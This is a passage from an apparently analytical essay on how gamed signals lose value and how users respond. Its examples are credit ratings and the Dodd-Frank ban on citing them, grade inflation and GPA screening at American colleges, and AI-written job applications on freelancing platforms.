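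Newcomers are a weaker safeguard than the reply suggests, though. Nguyen's definition includes "shortcut" cases, in which people who haven't yet worked out their values adopt ready-made ones. The law school applicants, who seemed most captured, were newcomers. Outsiders are more likely to keep their own standard, but they often have little influence. The unhappy client can hire a different lawyer but doesn't decide whom law schools admit.

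The reply therefore works best when failure hurts people regardless of what they have come to value, as when a borrower stops paying. It is less convincing for education and research, where people learn what counts as good work partly from the institutions that measure it. Nguyen doesn't claim to know how captured people can free themselves. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes a passage near the end of *The Score*: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

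### Users who don't pay for the error

Even a user who notices that a signal has failed may have little to gain from dropping it. If a bond defaults, the people whose savings were invested in it lose money. The fund manager who chose it loses much less, and can point to its excellent rating. John and colleagues expect proxies to drift furthest from their goals where the people using them face little pressure to get things right, as in some public institutions.

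Credit ratings are the clearest case of a signal with many users who don't bear the losses from its errors. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. The agencies earned most of their fees from the issuers whose securities they rated, which gave them a reason to rate generously.

In the years before 2008, credit rating agencies gave AAA ratings to many securities made from subprime mortgages. This could make sense in principle because issuers pooled thousands of mortgages and divided the payments into slices, with losses falling on the junior slices first. If the junior slices made up 20% of the pool, holders of the AAA slice would lose nothing until losses passed 20%. The safety of the AAA slice therefore depended on whether the junior slices were large enough to absorb the losses on the loans in the pool.

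Rajan and colleagues looked at pools of mortgages from 2005 and 2006 to see whether the cushions were thicker where their default model would later prove most wrong. They found a weak relationship at best, and conclude that the agencies either didn't realize the loans had become worse or chose to overlook it. An index based on AAA slices of subprime mortgages fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007. Those were market prices during a panic, so the fall probably overstates how wrong the ratings were, though AAA securities are supposed to give investors very little reason to panic.

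Whitmore, a risk management specialist, argues that the credit rating agencies' dominant market positions gave them no incentive to update their models as lenders changed their methods. Part of that dominance came from the law. Lizarraga (2023), then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recalled that federal rules sometimes required people to use the ratings.

Rules on bank capital are an example. Regulators make banks fund part of their assets with shareholders' money to absorb losses, and they required less of it for highly rated securities. A bank might suspect that a AAA mortgage security was much riskier than its rating implied, but holding it still used up less capital than holding a lower-rated security that the bank considered safer. The rating was therefore valuable to the bank even if it carried no information, and issuers had good reason to seek high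 ratings even if no buyer believed them. The third premise fails in such a market because users can't drop the signal while the rules that bind them depend on it.

Congress tried to remove this obstacle in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. Section 939A told federal agencies to replace all references to credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. The section takes up only 24 lines of the 848-page act, according to HousingWire's *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule*, but agencies took a very long time to carry it out.

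GlobalCapital's *Fed Needs To Remove 46 Credit-Rating Rule References* reports that the Federal Reserve had 46 references to credit ratings to remove from its rules and said it was still working out how. Most were in its capital requirements, according to the law firm Orrick's *Section 939A*. The ban also delayed new American rules on bank capital because they were based on international standards from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which relied on ratings. *OCC seeking change to rating ban in Dodd-Frank, reveals Walsh* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, was asking Congress to allow some limited use of ratings again.

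The SEC initially moved faster than the banking agencies. In 2011 it replaced credit ratings in its rules on which issuers could use a short registration form (SEC, 2011), while the banking agencies were still removing them from regulations on international banking in 2018 (Meinert, 2018). But the SEC did not remove them from Regulation M, which restricts trading by people involved in a securities offering, until June 2023, almost thirteen years after the Dodd-Frank Act passed (Peirce, 2023).

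These agencies had seen a spectacular failure and were under a clear legal order to act on it, but they often lacked a replacement for the rating. For Regulation M, the SEC chose a standard that relies on credit risk models, which Lizarraga said would minimize the risk of manipulation. The standard may well be harder to manipulate than a rating, but Rajan and colleagues warn that market participants can undermine any regulation that relies on statistical models of default.

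Section 939A also limited only what federal regulators could write into their rules, so investors could go on using ratings. In a note for the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, Mollengarden calls this a mismatch between diagnosis and prescription, since Congress was worried that investors relied too heavily on ratings but responded by deleting references to them. An investor who had trusted ratings because everyone else did would still have that reason to trust them.

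Outside federal rules, ratings have kept much of their official role. They remain an important part of how the riskiness of bank assets is measured under the Basel standards, according to the law firm Chapman and Cutler, although American rules can't refer to them. State insurance regulators, whom section 939A doesn't bind, also still use ratings to decide how much capital insurers need. How much weight investors gave to ratings in 2025 and 2026 is less clear. But ratings have clearly survived both a famous failure and an act of Congress meant to reduce reliance on them, which is evidence against the view that users abandon a discredited signal.

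### When a weak signal is worth keeping

Users may have good reason to keep relying on a failing signal, because getting better information can take more effort than it is worth. The biologists Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford made this argument about animals in *The corruption of honest signalling* (1991). They argued that many of their colleagues had overlooked the burden on the receiver. Those colleagues held that animal signals must be honest, meaning that they reliably reflect the signaller's quality, because only a strong animal can sustain a demanding display.

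A red deer stag that wants to assess a rival by its roaring has to roar back at full rate, and both animals may end up exhausted. A female who judges males by how long they display has to spend time watching, which may expose her to predators. When the extra information isn't worth the effort, time or risk, receivers do better to rely on a signal that is easier to assess but less reliable, such as a patch of plumage that usually goes with high status.

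Signals that are easy to produce allow cheating, so receivers occasionally *probe*, or test a signaller properly. Probing is more worthwhile when cheats are common, which keeps their numbers down, but it isn't worth doing often enough to eliminate them. Dawkins and Guilford conclude that a signal can remain in use indefinitely with some cheating. Receivers stop using it only if cheats take over completely.

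The same reasoning applies to an employer. Suppose hiring someone who has gamed a credential costs the employer 100, and a thorough assessment costs 20 and always exposes gaming. If a share *q* of applicants with the credential have gamed it, assessing one of them saves the employer 100*q* on average, so assessment is worthwhile only if *q* is above 20%. Below that, the employer is right to trust the credential, even though up to a fifth of the applicants who hold it may have gamed it.

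Suppose also that an applicant gains 30 by gaming the credential if nobody checks, but loses 60 if caught. Gaming then breaks even when employers check one applicant in three. If they check less often, gaming spreads until checking becomes worthwhile, and if they check more often, gaming declines. The system balances when 20% of credentials are gamed and employers check a third of all credentials. The credential is still useful because it saves employers from assessing everyone who lacks it.

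If gaming becomes more profitable in this example, employers check more often, but the share of gamed credentials at the balance point stays at 20%. That share changes with the cost of checking, and would settle at 10% if a thorough assessment cost 10 instead of 20.

How much the user has at stake also matters. If a bad hire cost 200, employers would tolerate gaming only up to 10%. Dawkins and Guilford cite a similar pattern in birds, which were more likely to respect a rival's status badge when food was scattered than when it was concentrated and worth fighting over. This evidence is more favourable to the optimist, since it suggests that users look past an easy signal when a mistake would do them more harm. But they need another way to judge. A bird can always start a fight to find out how strong its rival is, whereas an employer may have no affordable test of how good an applicant will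 be at the job.

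## College grades and the employers who stopped screening on them

Employers could stop using grades more easily than banks could stop using credit ratings, because no regulation required employers to consider grades. The share of American employers who screened graduates by grade point average (GPA, the mean of a student's grades with an A counted as 4, a B as 3 and so on) fell by about half between 2018 and 2022. The optimistic argument started from a similar example.

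### How far grades rose

Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, report that the average grade at American colleges rose from about 2.4 (a little above a C+) in 1960 to about 3.0 (a B) in 2006. Because the scale usually stops at an A, the rise also narrowed the differences among the better students' grades.

Harvard is an extreme case. Claybaugh's *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (2025) uses the university's own figures to show that A's rose from 24% of all grades in 2005 to 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded* gives 20% for 2005, which doesn't match the university's count. Harvard's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) gives two-thirds for the most recent year, but as a share of letter grades only. By 2025 a student needed a GPA of 3.989 to graduate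 with highest honours, and eligibility depended on the fifth decimal place.

Much of this is gaming in the sense used so far, though hardly anyone had to cheat. Students look for "gems", courses that almost guarantee an A. Instructors compete for enrolments and worry that students will punish strict grading in their course evaluations, though grades predict those evaluations only slightly. Claybaugh, Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, also blames the college's appeals to instructors to go easy on struggling students, and a shift from exams to small, frequent assignments that reward effort more than mastery.

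Students may also have improved, but that is hard to check at a college without a common exam. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) points out that grades in American high schools have risen by nearly half a letter grade in forty years, and standardized test scores haven't kept pace.

### The employer survey

The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) surveys recruiters every autumn about the next class of graduates and updates the results in spring. It asks whether they use GPA as an initial criterion for screening candidates. The table gives the autumn answers, next to the share of employers who planned to hire more graduates than the year before.

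| Edition | Autumn of survey | Screen by GPA | Plan to hire more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2018 | 73% | 39% |
| 2020 | 2019 | 63% | 46% |
| 2021 | 2020 | 57% | 17% |
| 2022 | 2021 | 46% | 60% |
| 2023 | 2022 | 37% | 51% |
| 2024 | 2023 | 38% | 28% |
| 2025 | 2024 | 46% | 27% |
| 2026 | 2025 | 42% | – |

NACE has published two different 2025 figures for the share of employers that screen on grades. Gatta (2024), NACE's director of research, reports 46%, from a survey of 237 employers in August and September 2024. NACE's *Job Outlook 2025 Spring Update* (2025) reports 38.1%, under a headline about the third straight year below 40%. That figure comes from a survey of 216 employers in February and March 2025, about 170 of whom answered this question. NACE's chart compares the new spring figure with autumn figures from earlier years and omits the 46%. In the autumn surveys alone, screening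 fell to a low of 37% and then partly recovered.

The recovery is less certain than the fall. Even if the respondents were a random sample of employers, surveys this small would have a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. Chance alone could explain the difference between the two figures for 2025, but not the fall from 73% to 37%. The respondents also aren't a random sample, and fewer than a quarter of eligible NACE members answered the 2026 survey.

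The 42% comes from NACE's *Employer Use of Skills-Based Hiring Practices Grows* and is still the latest figure. The University of Florida's *Breaking Down the Data*, a June 2026 summary, also uses it, and no 2027 edition had turned up by early December.

### Did inflation drive employers away?

The timing is hard to explain if employers stopped screening on grades because grades had become uninformative. After half a century of rising grades, 73% of employers still screened on them. That share then halved in four years, and grades can't have lost anything close to half their remaining information in that time.

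A cut-off could account for part of the delay. A minimum of 3.0 rejects many applicants when the average is 2.4 but far fewer once the average has passed 3.0, and eventually the filter isn't worth running. But recruiters can raise the cut-off, and some have. A Princeton student quoted in WORLD's *What's in an A?* complained that many internships required a 3.5 or 3.6. Inflation also can't explain why screening rose again after 2023, unless grades had become more informative by then, and nothing suggests they had.

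The labour market may explain part of the fall in screening, but it probably wasn't the main cause. Employers who struggle to fill jobs are less able to turn applicants away, which fits the middle of the table. Hiring plans were strongest in the autumns of 2021 and 2022, when screening fell by ten points and then nine, and screening recovered somewhat when hiring cooled. But screening also fell in 2020, when only 17% of employers planned to hire more and 31% planned to hire fewer. And if a tight market had been the main cause, screening should have returned to near its old level in the slack market that followed, but by the 2026 edition it had regained only about five of the 36 points it had lost.

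The pandemic made grades harder to interpret because many instructors relaxed their requirements while teaching remotely. At Harvard, the share of A's jumped during the year of remote teaching and then levelled off. But the share of employers screening by GPA had already dropped from 73% to 63% by the autumn of 2019, before the pandemic. Most of the class of 2026 started college in 2022, after remote teaching had ended, and employers hiring from that class were still much less likely to screen by GPA than employers in 2018.

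NACE attributes the change to skills-based hiring, in which employers assess what candidates can do and give less weight to their credentials. This explanation is partly circular, because an employer who drops GPA and looks at skills has adopted skills-based hiring. But it does suggest a motive other than distrust of grades. When NACE asked employers why they accept experience in place of a degree for some jobs, the most common answers were a focus on skills and a wider pool of applicants. Employers could want both even if every grade were accurate.

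Grade inflation probably made it easier for employers to stop screening on GPA, but it did not determine when they stopped. Recruiters who were short of applicants in 2021 would drop the filter that seemed least useful, and by then GPA was a good candidate. Many managed without it and had no strong reason to bring it back. This only partly supports the optimistic argument, because employers seem to have needed outside pressure to drop a weakened signal, and that pressure may be absent when the next signal weakens.

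Employers can also drop the cut-off and still consider grades. Harvard's proposal reports that employers set a minimum GPA for only 3.0% of the jobs and 10.5% of the internships they post there. None of the six top finance and consulting firms sets one. Yet the students those firms hire have a median GPA of 3.89, compared with 3.82 for students who go to other employers. The firms may still look at grades, or they may select for other qualities that correlate with good grades. Some employers that seem in the survey to have abandoned grades could therefore just be discounting them.

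### What employers use instead

Employers who don't screen by GPA use much the same information as those who do. University of Oregon's *2026 Job Market Trends Every Student Should Know* gives the figures from NACE's 2026 edition. Among employers who don't screen by GPA, 94% consider a candidate's major, compared with 96% of those who do. The figures are 81% and 82% for experience in the industry, and 79% and 87% for an internship in the industry. Among those who don't screen by GPA, 74% consider an internship with their own organization. So most employers who dropped the GPA seem to have relied more on the other information they already used, rather than replacing the GPA with a better signal.

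Skills tests would be closer to the optimist's idea of a signal that is hard to fake, but they are less common than the phrase "skills-based hiring" suggests. In the 2026 survey, 70% of employers said they used this approach, up from 65% a year earlier. When NACE asked such employers about their methods in early 2025, 87% named behaviour-based interviews, in which candidates describe how they handled past situations, and 67% scanned résumés for particular skills. Only 23% used their own assessment, and 18% used one bought from outside. An interviewer who asks about a past project may well learn something, but still relies on the candidate's account.

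Dropping the GPA screen most clearly helps students with middling grades and good work experience. A student whose grades suffered from hard courses or a bad first year is no longer rejected at the outset. In the spring of 2025, nearly half of the employers who didn't screen by GPA gave weight to part-time jobs candidates had worked to pay for college, which should help some poorer students. Employers who didn't screen were also less likely to consider a college's reputation (27%, compared with 41% of those who did).

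Students with excellent grades and little else lose out when employers stop screening on grades. PennWest's *Internship Experience Often the Deciding Factor Between Equal Candidates* (2026) reports that when employers choose between two equally qualified candidates, internships with the organization or in its industry influence them most. A GPA of 3.0 or more ranks below general work experience, leadership positions and extracurricular activities. But employers also select their interns, so part of the selection now happens a year or two earlier, when they know even less about the candidates. Getting an internship can also depend on whom a student's parents know, whereas every student gets grades.

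Harvard's subcommittee on grading similarly complains that employers and admissions officers who found Harvard transcripts uninformative fell back on informal networks, which favour students with connections. The subcommittee was arguing for a reform and doesn't say how often this happens. Still, users may replace a failed signal with one that is less fair, even if it predicts just as well, and the optimistic argument leaves out this possibility. Knowing what employers want matters too, and most students don't know how to prepare for skills-based hiring, according to NACE's *Skills-Based Hiring Grows, but College Students Don't Fully Understand It* (2026).

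### Whether students learned more

According to the fifth premise, effort returns to the underlying good once users stop rewarding the gamed signal. Grades are an awkward case because students raise them by studying as well as by gaming. If employers stop looking at grades, a student has less reason to hunt for easy courses but also less reason to study for exams.

From the autumn of 2014, Wellesley, a small and selective women's college near Boston, put only a pass or fail on students' records for their first semester, while instructors kept noting letter grades that didn't count. *Making the (Letter) Grade* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2024) compared students just before and just after the change. Those after it were more willing to take science and mathematics courses, which grade more strictly, as critics of grades would hope. But they didn't take more of those courses in later semesters,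 and their first-semester letter grades fell by 0.13 points, or 23% of a standard deviation. Some of the fall could reflect the stricter courses. The simplest explanation for the rest is that students worked less.

Wellesley removed the signal for everyone at once, for one semester. When a single employer drops a grade cut-off, law schools and other employers still look at grades, so the effect should be weaker. It would probably still go in the same direction, which is the opposite of the direction the optimist's argument requires.

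Denning and colleagues studied what happens when grades stay on the record but become easier to get. Their data cover high schools in Los Angeles and Maryland, so they don't show what happens at college. For each mathematics and English teacher, they measured how much higher the teacher's grades were than the students' test scores and earlier records would predict, and then followed the students.

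Students who spent a year with teachers one standard deviation more lenient than average had slightly lower test scores the next year, by about 0.02 standard deviations in Los Angeles. In Maryland, where Denning and colleagues could link school records to later wages, such students were 0.6 percentage points less likely to be enrolled in further education the year after they were due to finish high school. They also earned between $56 and $145 less a year over the first six years after that date.

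These effects are small for each student. The paper's best-known figure, $213,872, is the combined lifetime earnings lost by the roughly 92 students one lenient teacher has in a year, or about $2,300 each. Calculating it requires assuming that the percentage loss seen in the first few years lasts for a whole career.

Leniency did help when teachers were unusually reluctant to fail students. These teachers reduced the number who had to repeat a year and raised high school graduation rates, especially among weaker students, with no measurable loss in later test scores. But fewer of their students went on to complete a bachelor's degree.

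Denning and colleagues argue that general leniency does harm because students who can get the same grade with less study will study less. In their account, students work for higher grades partly because of what those grades convey to employers and universities. If that's right, inflation weakens the incentive to study by making an A easier to get, and the incentive weakens further when employers stop screening on grades, because an A is then worth less.

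Harvard students reported spending 6.30 hours a week outside class on each course in the spring of 2025, up from 5.55 ten years earlier, while the share of A's grew by half. They were also taking more courses. These figures are self-reported, and they measure time rather than learning. Instructors in reading-heavy subjects told Claybaugh that they had cut readings or replaced novels with short stories, and several students said they could have aced some of their final exams on the first day of class.

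According to Claybaugh, students have changed what they do once an A is safe. Some add a second concentration (Harvard's word for a major) or work towards a master's degree at the same time. Others put their energy into pre-professional clubs because they feel that grades no longer set them apart. Moskowitz recounts that an earlier Harvard report also described students investing more and more in extracurricular activities. Some of that effort produces real skill, but students made these choices to be noticed, and they would probably have chosen differently if their aim had been to learn. No study has measured whether American students learned more after employers dropped GPA cut-offs, and the indirect evidence gives little reason to expect that they did.

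### Princeton and Wellesley try to repair the signal

Abandonment could help indirectly. If employers stop screening on grades, colleges may want to win them back by making grades informative again. Colleges control their own grading, so they are well placed to do this, and a few have tried.

In April 2004, when nearly 48% of grades at Princeton were in the A range (A+, A or A−), the faculty adopted a policy to reduce that share. It recommended that each department, over time, limit A-range grades to 35% in course work and 55% in independent work, according to *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies Regarding Assessment* (Eisgruber, 2013). Grades became more consistent across departments, but the university never reached its target. In 2010–13, the share was still 41.8%, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. A committee later found that grades had started falling a year before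 the faculty adopted the policy, so the policy did not cause all of the decline.

That committee recommended dropping the targets, and the faculty agreed in October 2014. The committee thought that people too often mistook the targets for quotas and that students felt they were "competing for a limited resource of A grades" (Princeton, 2014). Students also feared for their job prospects. The student who complained about cut-offs of 3.5 and 3.6 added that employers "don't care what school you go to or that Princeton has grade deflation". The committee didn't find that Princeton's graduates were at a disadvantage, but the fear was reasonable. A recruiter with a fixed cut-off treats a 3.4 from a strict college as worse than a 3.6 from a lenient one. A college that deflates alone therefore makes its grades more informative to recruiters who account for its strictness, but hurts its students with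 recruiters who don't.

By 2024–25, two-thirds of Princeton's grades were in the A range. The Daily Princetonian's *As peer institutions consider changes, 'no plans' to cap A grades* (2026) reports that the dean of the college has no intention of acting. According to Princeton's latest grading report, some instructors now give the A+ to a fixed share of students at the top of the class, although the rules reserve it for exceptional work.

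Wellesley adopted a cap on average grades the same year as Princeton, and Butcher and colleagues had good data on its effects. From the autumn of 2004, the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students was not supposed to exceed 3.33, a B+. The sciences and economics already graded below that, so Butcher and colleagues could compare the departments that had to change with those that didn't.

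The cap made grades a better signal of performance. Grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to the others, and students there became 14 percentage points less likely to get a straight A. Instructors mostly lowered grades to the B range and gave few additional C's. Grades fell more for students who had arrived with low test scores (about 0.3 points) and for Black students (0.36). Butcher and colleagues suggest that inflated grades had been hiding differences in performance. Employers could learn more from the new grades, often about the students who had the most to lose.

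The departments that complied lost enrolments and majors compared with the others, and students rated their professors lower. Strict grading therefore hurts a department within a college much as it hurts a college among its rivals. Wellesley's faculty later voted to lift the cap. The study doesn't measure learning, so it doesn't show whether students in the capped courses studied harder.

### Harvard's cap

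Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 in May 2026 to limit A's in each course to 20% of the students plus four. Instructors can give six A's in a course of ten students and 24 in a course of a hundred. The subcommittee expects A's to make up about 34% of grades overall. The cap starts in autumn 2027 and covers only the straight A, so instructors can still give as many A-minuses as they like.

The faculty also voted to base internal honours on a student's average percentile rank, which reflects where the student stood in each course. A course can opt out of the cap only if it uses satisfactory and unsatisfactory grades for everyone, and it then doesn't count towards honours. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* reports that 85% of students who answered a February survey opposed the cap. The college will review the cap after three years.

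Harvard's *Grading Policy Proposal Questions Summary* (2026) answers the objection that similar policies failed at other colleges by pointing out that the new cap applies uniformly, does not limit A-minuses and specifies who enforces it. The uniform rule addresses the competition between instructors that hurt Wellesley's strict departments, but Harvard still has to compete with other colleges.

The users who abandon a metric may be the ones who push least to repair it. The subcommittee opened its case on external grades with employers and admissions officers who said they no longer learned anything useful from Harvard transcripts, but employers hardly pressed for a change. When asked about one, recruiters wanted only enough notice to adjust their expectations. The strongest support came from the deans of admissions at law and medical schools, who unanimously agreed that the cap would make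 grades more useful. One called Harvard's grades "almost useless", and the deans were relying on standardized admission tests more than they liked. They still wanted to use grades, whereas an employer who has moved on to internships has little reason to campaign for better transcripts.

Harvard was also dissatisfied with its own grades. It needed them to award prizes and honours, but students with a perfect 4.0 would soon have outnumbered the places for highest honours. Many instructors wanted to grade more strictly but were afraid of losing students. The college might well have acted for these reasons alone.

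Employers who stopped screening on GPA probably helped mainly by making stricter grading less risky for students. Princeton deflated its grades when GPA cut-offs were common, and students had reason to think that a lower average would shut them out of jobs. Harvard's subcommittee could answer the same worry with NACE's figures and its own, which showed that few employers would apply a cut-off. But if employers come to trust Harvard's A again, it will become more valuable, which would revive the pressure to inflate it.

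The pressure has led to few fixes so far. Employers across the country stopped screening by GPA, but grades kept rising at Princeton and elsewhere. Hartman (2026), in *A Is for Average*, reports that graduates of Duke's college of arts and sciences needed a 3.95 for honours this year, up from 3.63 twenty-five years ago. Yale has floated an average of 3.0, according to WBUR's *Harvard faculty votes to limit A's in undergrad courses*. Harvard's example may influence other colleges more than Princeton's did, and several of the admissions deans predicted that others would follow. Cipriano (2026), in *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight*, notes that even before the vote, the share of A's at Harvard fell from 60% to 53% in a single semester after Claybaugh urged instructors to act. Princeton's grades also fell before its policy began, but that decline didn't last.

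A cap can make A's rarer without making anyone learn more, and much will depend on how instructors decide who gets one. In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, Rinard (2026), a philosophy professor, describes a plan for a Harvard course on happiness. Written exams on the main ideas, which any hard-working student can do well in, will determine whether a student's grade is in the A range. Very difficult multiple-choice exams will then separate the A's from the A-minuses. Rinard wants as many students as possible to master the material and points out that the easiest way to lower grades would be to teach it badly. The written exams give students a reason to learn the material, and the multiple-choice exams mainly serve to rank them.

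## AI-written job applications and the lack of a better signal

Employers who stopped screening on grades mostly used information they already had, but the fourth premise of the optimistic argument requires a better signal. Tailored cover letters are a good test of that premise. They began to lose their value to employers soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many employers reacted within months. How much employers could then learn about applicants depended on what other information they had.

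### Why employers read cover letters

A tailored letter can be informative even if the job involves no writing. In Spence's signalling model, a signal works because sending it costs less for people who are better at the job. Suppose a tailored letter improves an applicant's chances by an amount worth $5. A good programmer quickly sees what the job involves and can write the letter in $3 worth of time, while a weak one would need $8 worth. Only the good programmer sends one, so the employer can tell them apart. If the letter took $3 worth of time for both, both would send one and the employer would learn nothing. The same happens when a language model cuts the cost to a few cents for everyone.

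### What happened on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this change on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers on the site get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

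Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by having a language model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post and understood the task, and these counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. They rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18.

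Before ChatGPT, the average score was 5.2, and workers spent about a minute and a half on each application. Raising the score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $26. Employers had good reason to value high scores, because among workers who got the job, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of completing it with a five-star rating. Much of this link seems to reflect effort, since workers who spent longer on an application usually scored higher and were more likely to do the job well.

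In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. By the spring of 2024, proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, and a standard deviation of tailoring was worth only about $15 to employers. Galdin and Silbert write in their abstract that employers would pay for tailoring before language models "but not after", which overstates a fall of about 40%. But tailoring no longer predicted five-star completion, so employers were arguably still giving it too much weight. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted success, so careful applicants were still the better ones, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals.

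### What employers turned to

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site in the months around the tool's launch and measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between letter and job post. The link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%, and the decline began in the first month. Few employers on the site hire often enough to have learned from disappointing workers that tailoring had become a weaker signal. They may have heard about ChatGPT, or noticed how many polished letters they were getting. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring by about half, and the others by a little over a quarter.

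So employers noticed much faster than the rating agencies did with mortgages, probably because the cause was public knowledge. They also gave less weight to tailoring by applicants who hadn't used the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest, though ChatGPT may have written some of those too. An applicant who still writes a careful letter by hand therefore benefits less from the effort.

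Employers put more weight on work history instead. Cui and colleagues found that callbacks became 22% more strongly linked to the site's reputation score, which summarizes a worker's past jobs and reviews. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the value of one standard deviation of reputation rose from about $28 to $46.

Neither study found that employers on Freelancer.com became clearly more sensitive to price. But Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found that on Upwork, a similar site, price became more important after ChatGPT in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, while the skills and experience in workers' profiles became less important. This may have little to do with signals, because if AI lets less skilled people do the same work, employers have less reason to pay for skill.

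### Whether work history is a better signal

Galdin and Silbert built a statistical model that infers workers' ability from the effort they put into proposals. In this model, how closely workers tailored their proposals explained about 30% of the variation in ability before ChatGPT, while reputation, country and speed of application together explained about 3%. But this comparison favours the proposals, because the model only captures the kind of ability that proposals reveal.

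Reputation predicts five-star completion better than tailoring does. The pre-ChatGPT figures imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation went with a chance about eight percentage points higher, compared with about five for tailoring. This comparison has the opposite bias, in favor of reputation, because reputation is itself partly built from ratings, which can be inflated.

Even if reputation is the better signal, employers could already see it when the letters were still informative. Giving it more weight makes the best use of the remaining information but doesn't replace what the letters added. To recover fully what they lost, users need a new signal at least as informative as the gamed one was before the gaming, and without it even a sensible response can leave them knowing less.

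Galdin and Silbert used their model to simulate a market where proposals carried no information and everything else stayed as it was before ChatGPT. In this simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when they could no longer show they were worth it. Average wages fell by 5%.

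The simulation assumes that proposals became worthless, which hadn't quite happened by 2024. Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring, job completion or pay in the first five months after the tool's launch. In the simulation, employers ended up very slightly better off, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. If that's right, employers have little financial reason to look for a better signal, and able workers bear most of the loss.

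Newcomers stand to lose the most from a shift to work history. According to the model, employers before ChatGPT would pay about $87 more for a worker with a high reputation than for an otherwise similar one who had never had a job on the site. A good proposal was one of the few ways a newcomer could make up some of that difference. Cui and colleagues point out that first-time job seekers and college applicants may have no track record to offer in its place. Employers without a reputation score might rely on referrals, as Harvard's subcommittee said some did when transcripts became uninformative.

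### When AI makes a signal better

AI doesn't always make writing less informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 343 people wrote cover letters or start-up pitches. Each wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing in those fields judged whether each writer was an expert.

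When writers could use ChatGPT, the evaluators' errors rose by 4–9%, and their demand for more expensive evidence, such as background checks, rose by about 6–9%. This happened because the texts had become more alike, since ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more than experts. Deception can't explain it, as the evaluators knew which texts were written with ChatGPT's help.

The evaluators became more accurate at judging writers from non-English-speaking countries. ChatGPT helped the experts in this group more than the non-experts, perhaps because the experts knew enough of their field's vocabulary to direct it well. Cowgill and colleagues conclude that such a tool makes applications less informative when it lifts weak candidates towards strong ones, but can make them more informative when it mostly helps strong candidates who write poorly.

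### Polished prose in science

Journal editors have a similar problem with scientific writing, which they and their reviewers sometimes use as a rough guide to the quality of the research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analyzed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They used word patterns in the abstracts to identify likely AI help, and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length.

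Among papers without signs of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to have been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among papers with such signs, those with more complex writing were less likely to have been. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

An editor who knew which papers had AI help could still learn something from complex prose, by counting it against those papers. Without that knowledge, the two patterns tend to cancel out. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their detection method is imperfect and that the study doesn't show that AI caused the reversal. Scientists with weaker results may have relied more on AI.

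The old signal was also unfair to people who had to write in a second language. After researchers started using AI, those with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43–89% more papers, depending on the repository. The increase was 24–46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on the prose may instead judge papers by the authors' pedigree and university. That would undo some of this gain and leave unknown scientists in much the same position as freelancers with no reviews.

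### Cheaper tests of skill

Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI could also help editors by checking a paper's claims and methods. Similarly, if AI makes it easy to test what job applicants can do, it might provide the better signal that the fourth premise requires.

Having AI read the cover letters is unlikely to be enough. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference is unrelated to candidate quality, so applicants could benefit just by choosing the right model.

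Interviews are more promising. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then assessed all the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. Those offers don't seem to have been mistakes, because more of these applicants started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more job-relevant information.

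Recruiters also gave more weight to a standardized test when the AI had done the interview, according to the study's earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. The experiment also compared AI with human interviewers, so it shows that AI can interview well but not that the interview replaces what cover letters used to add.

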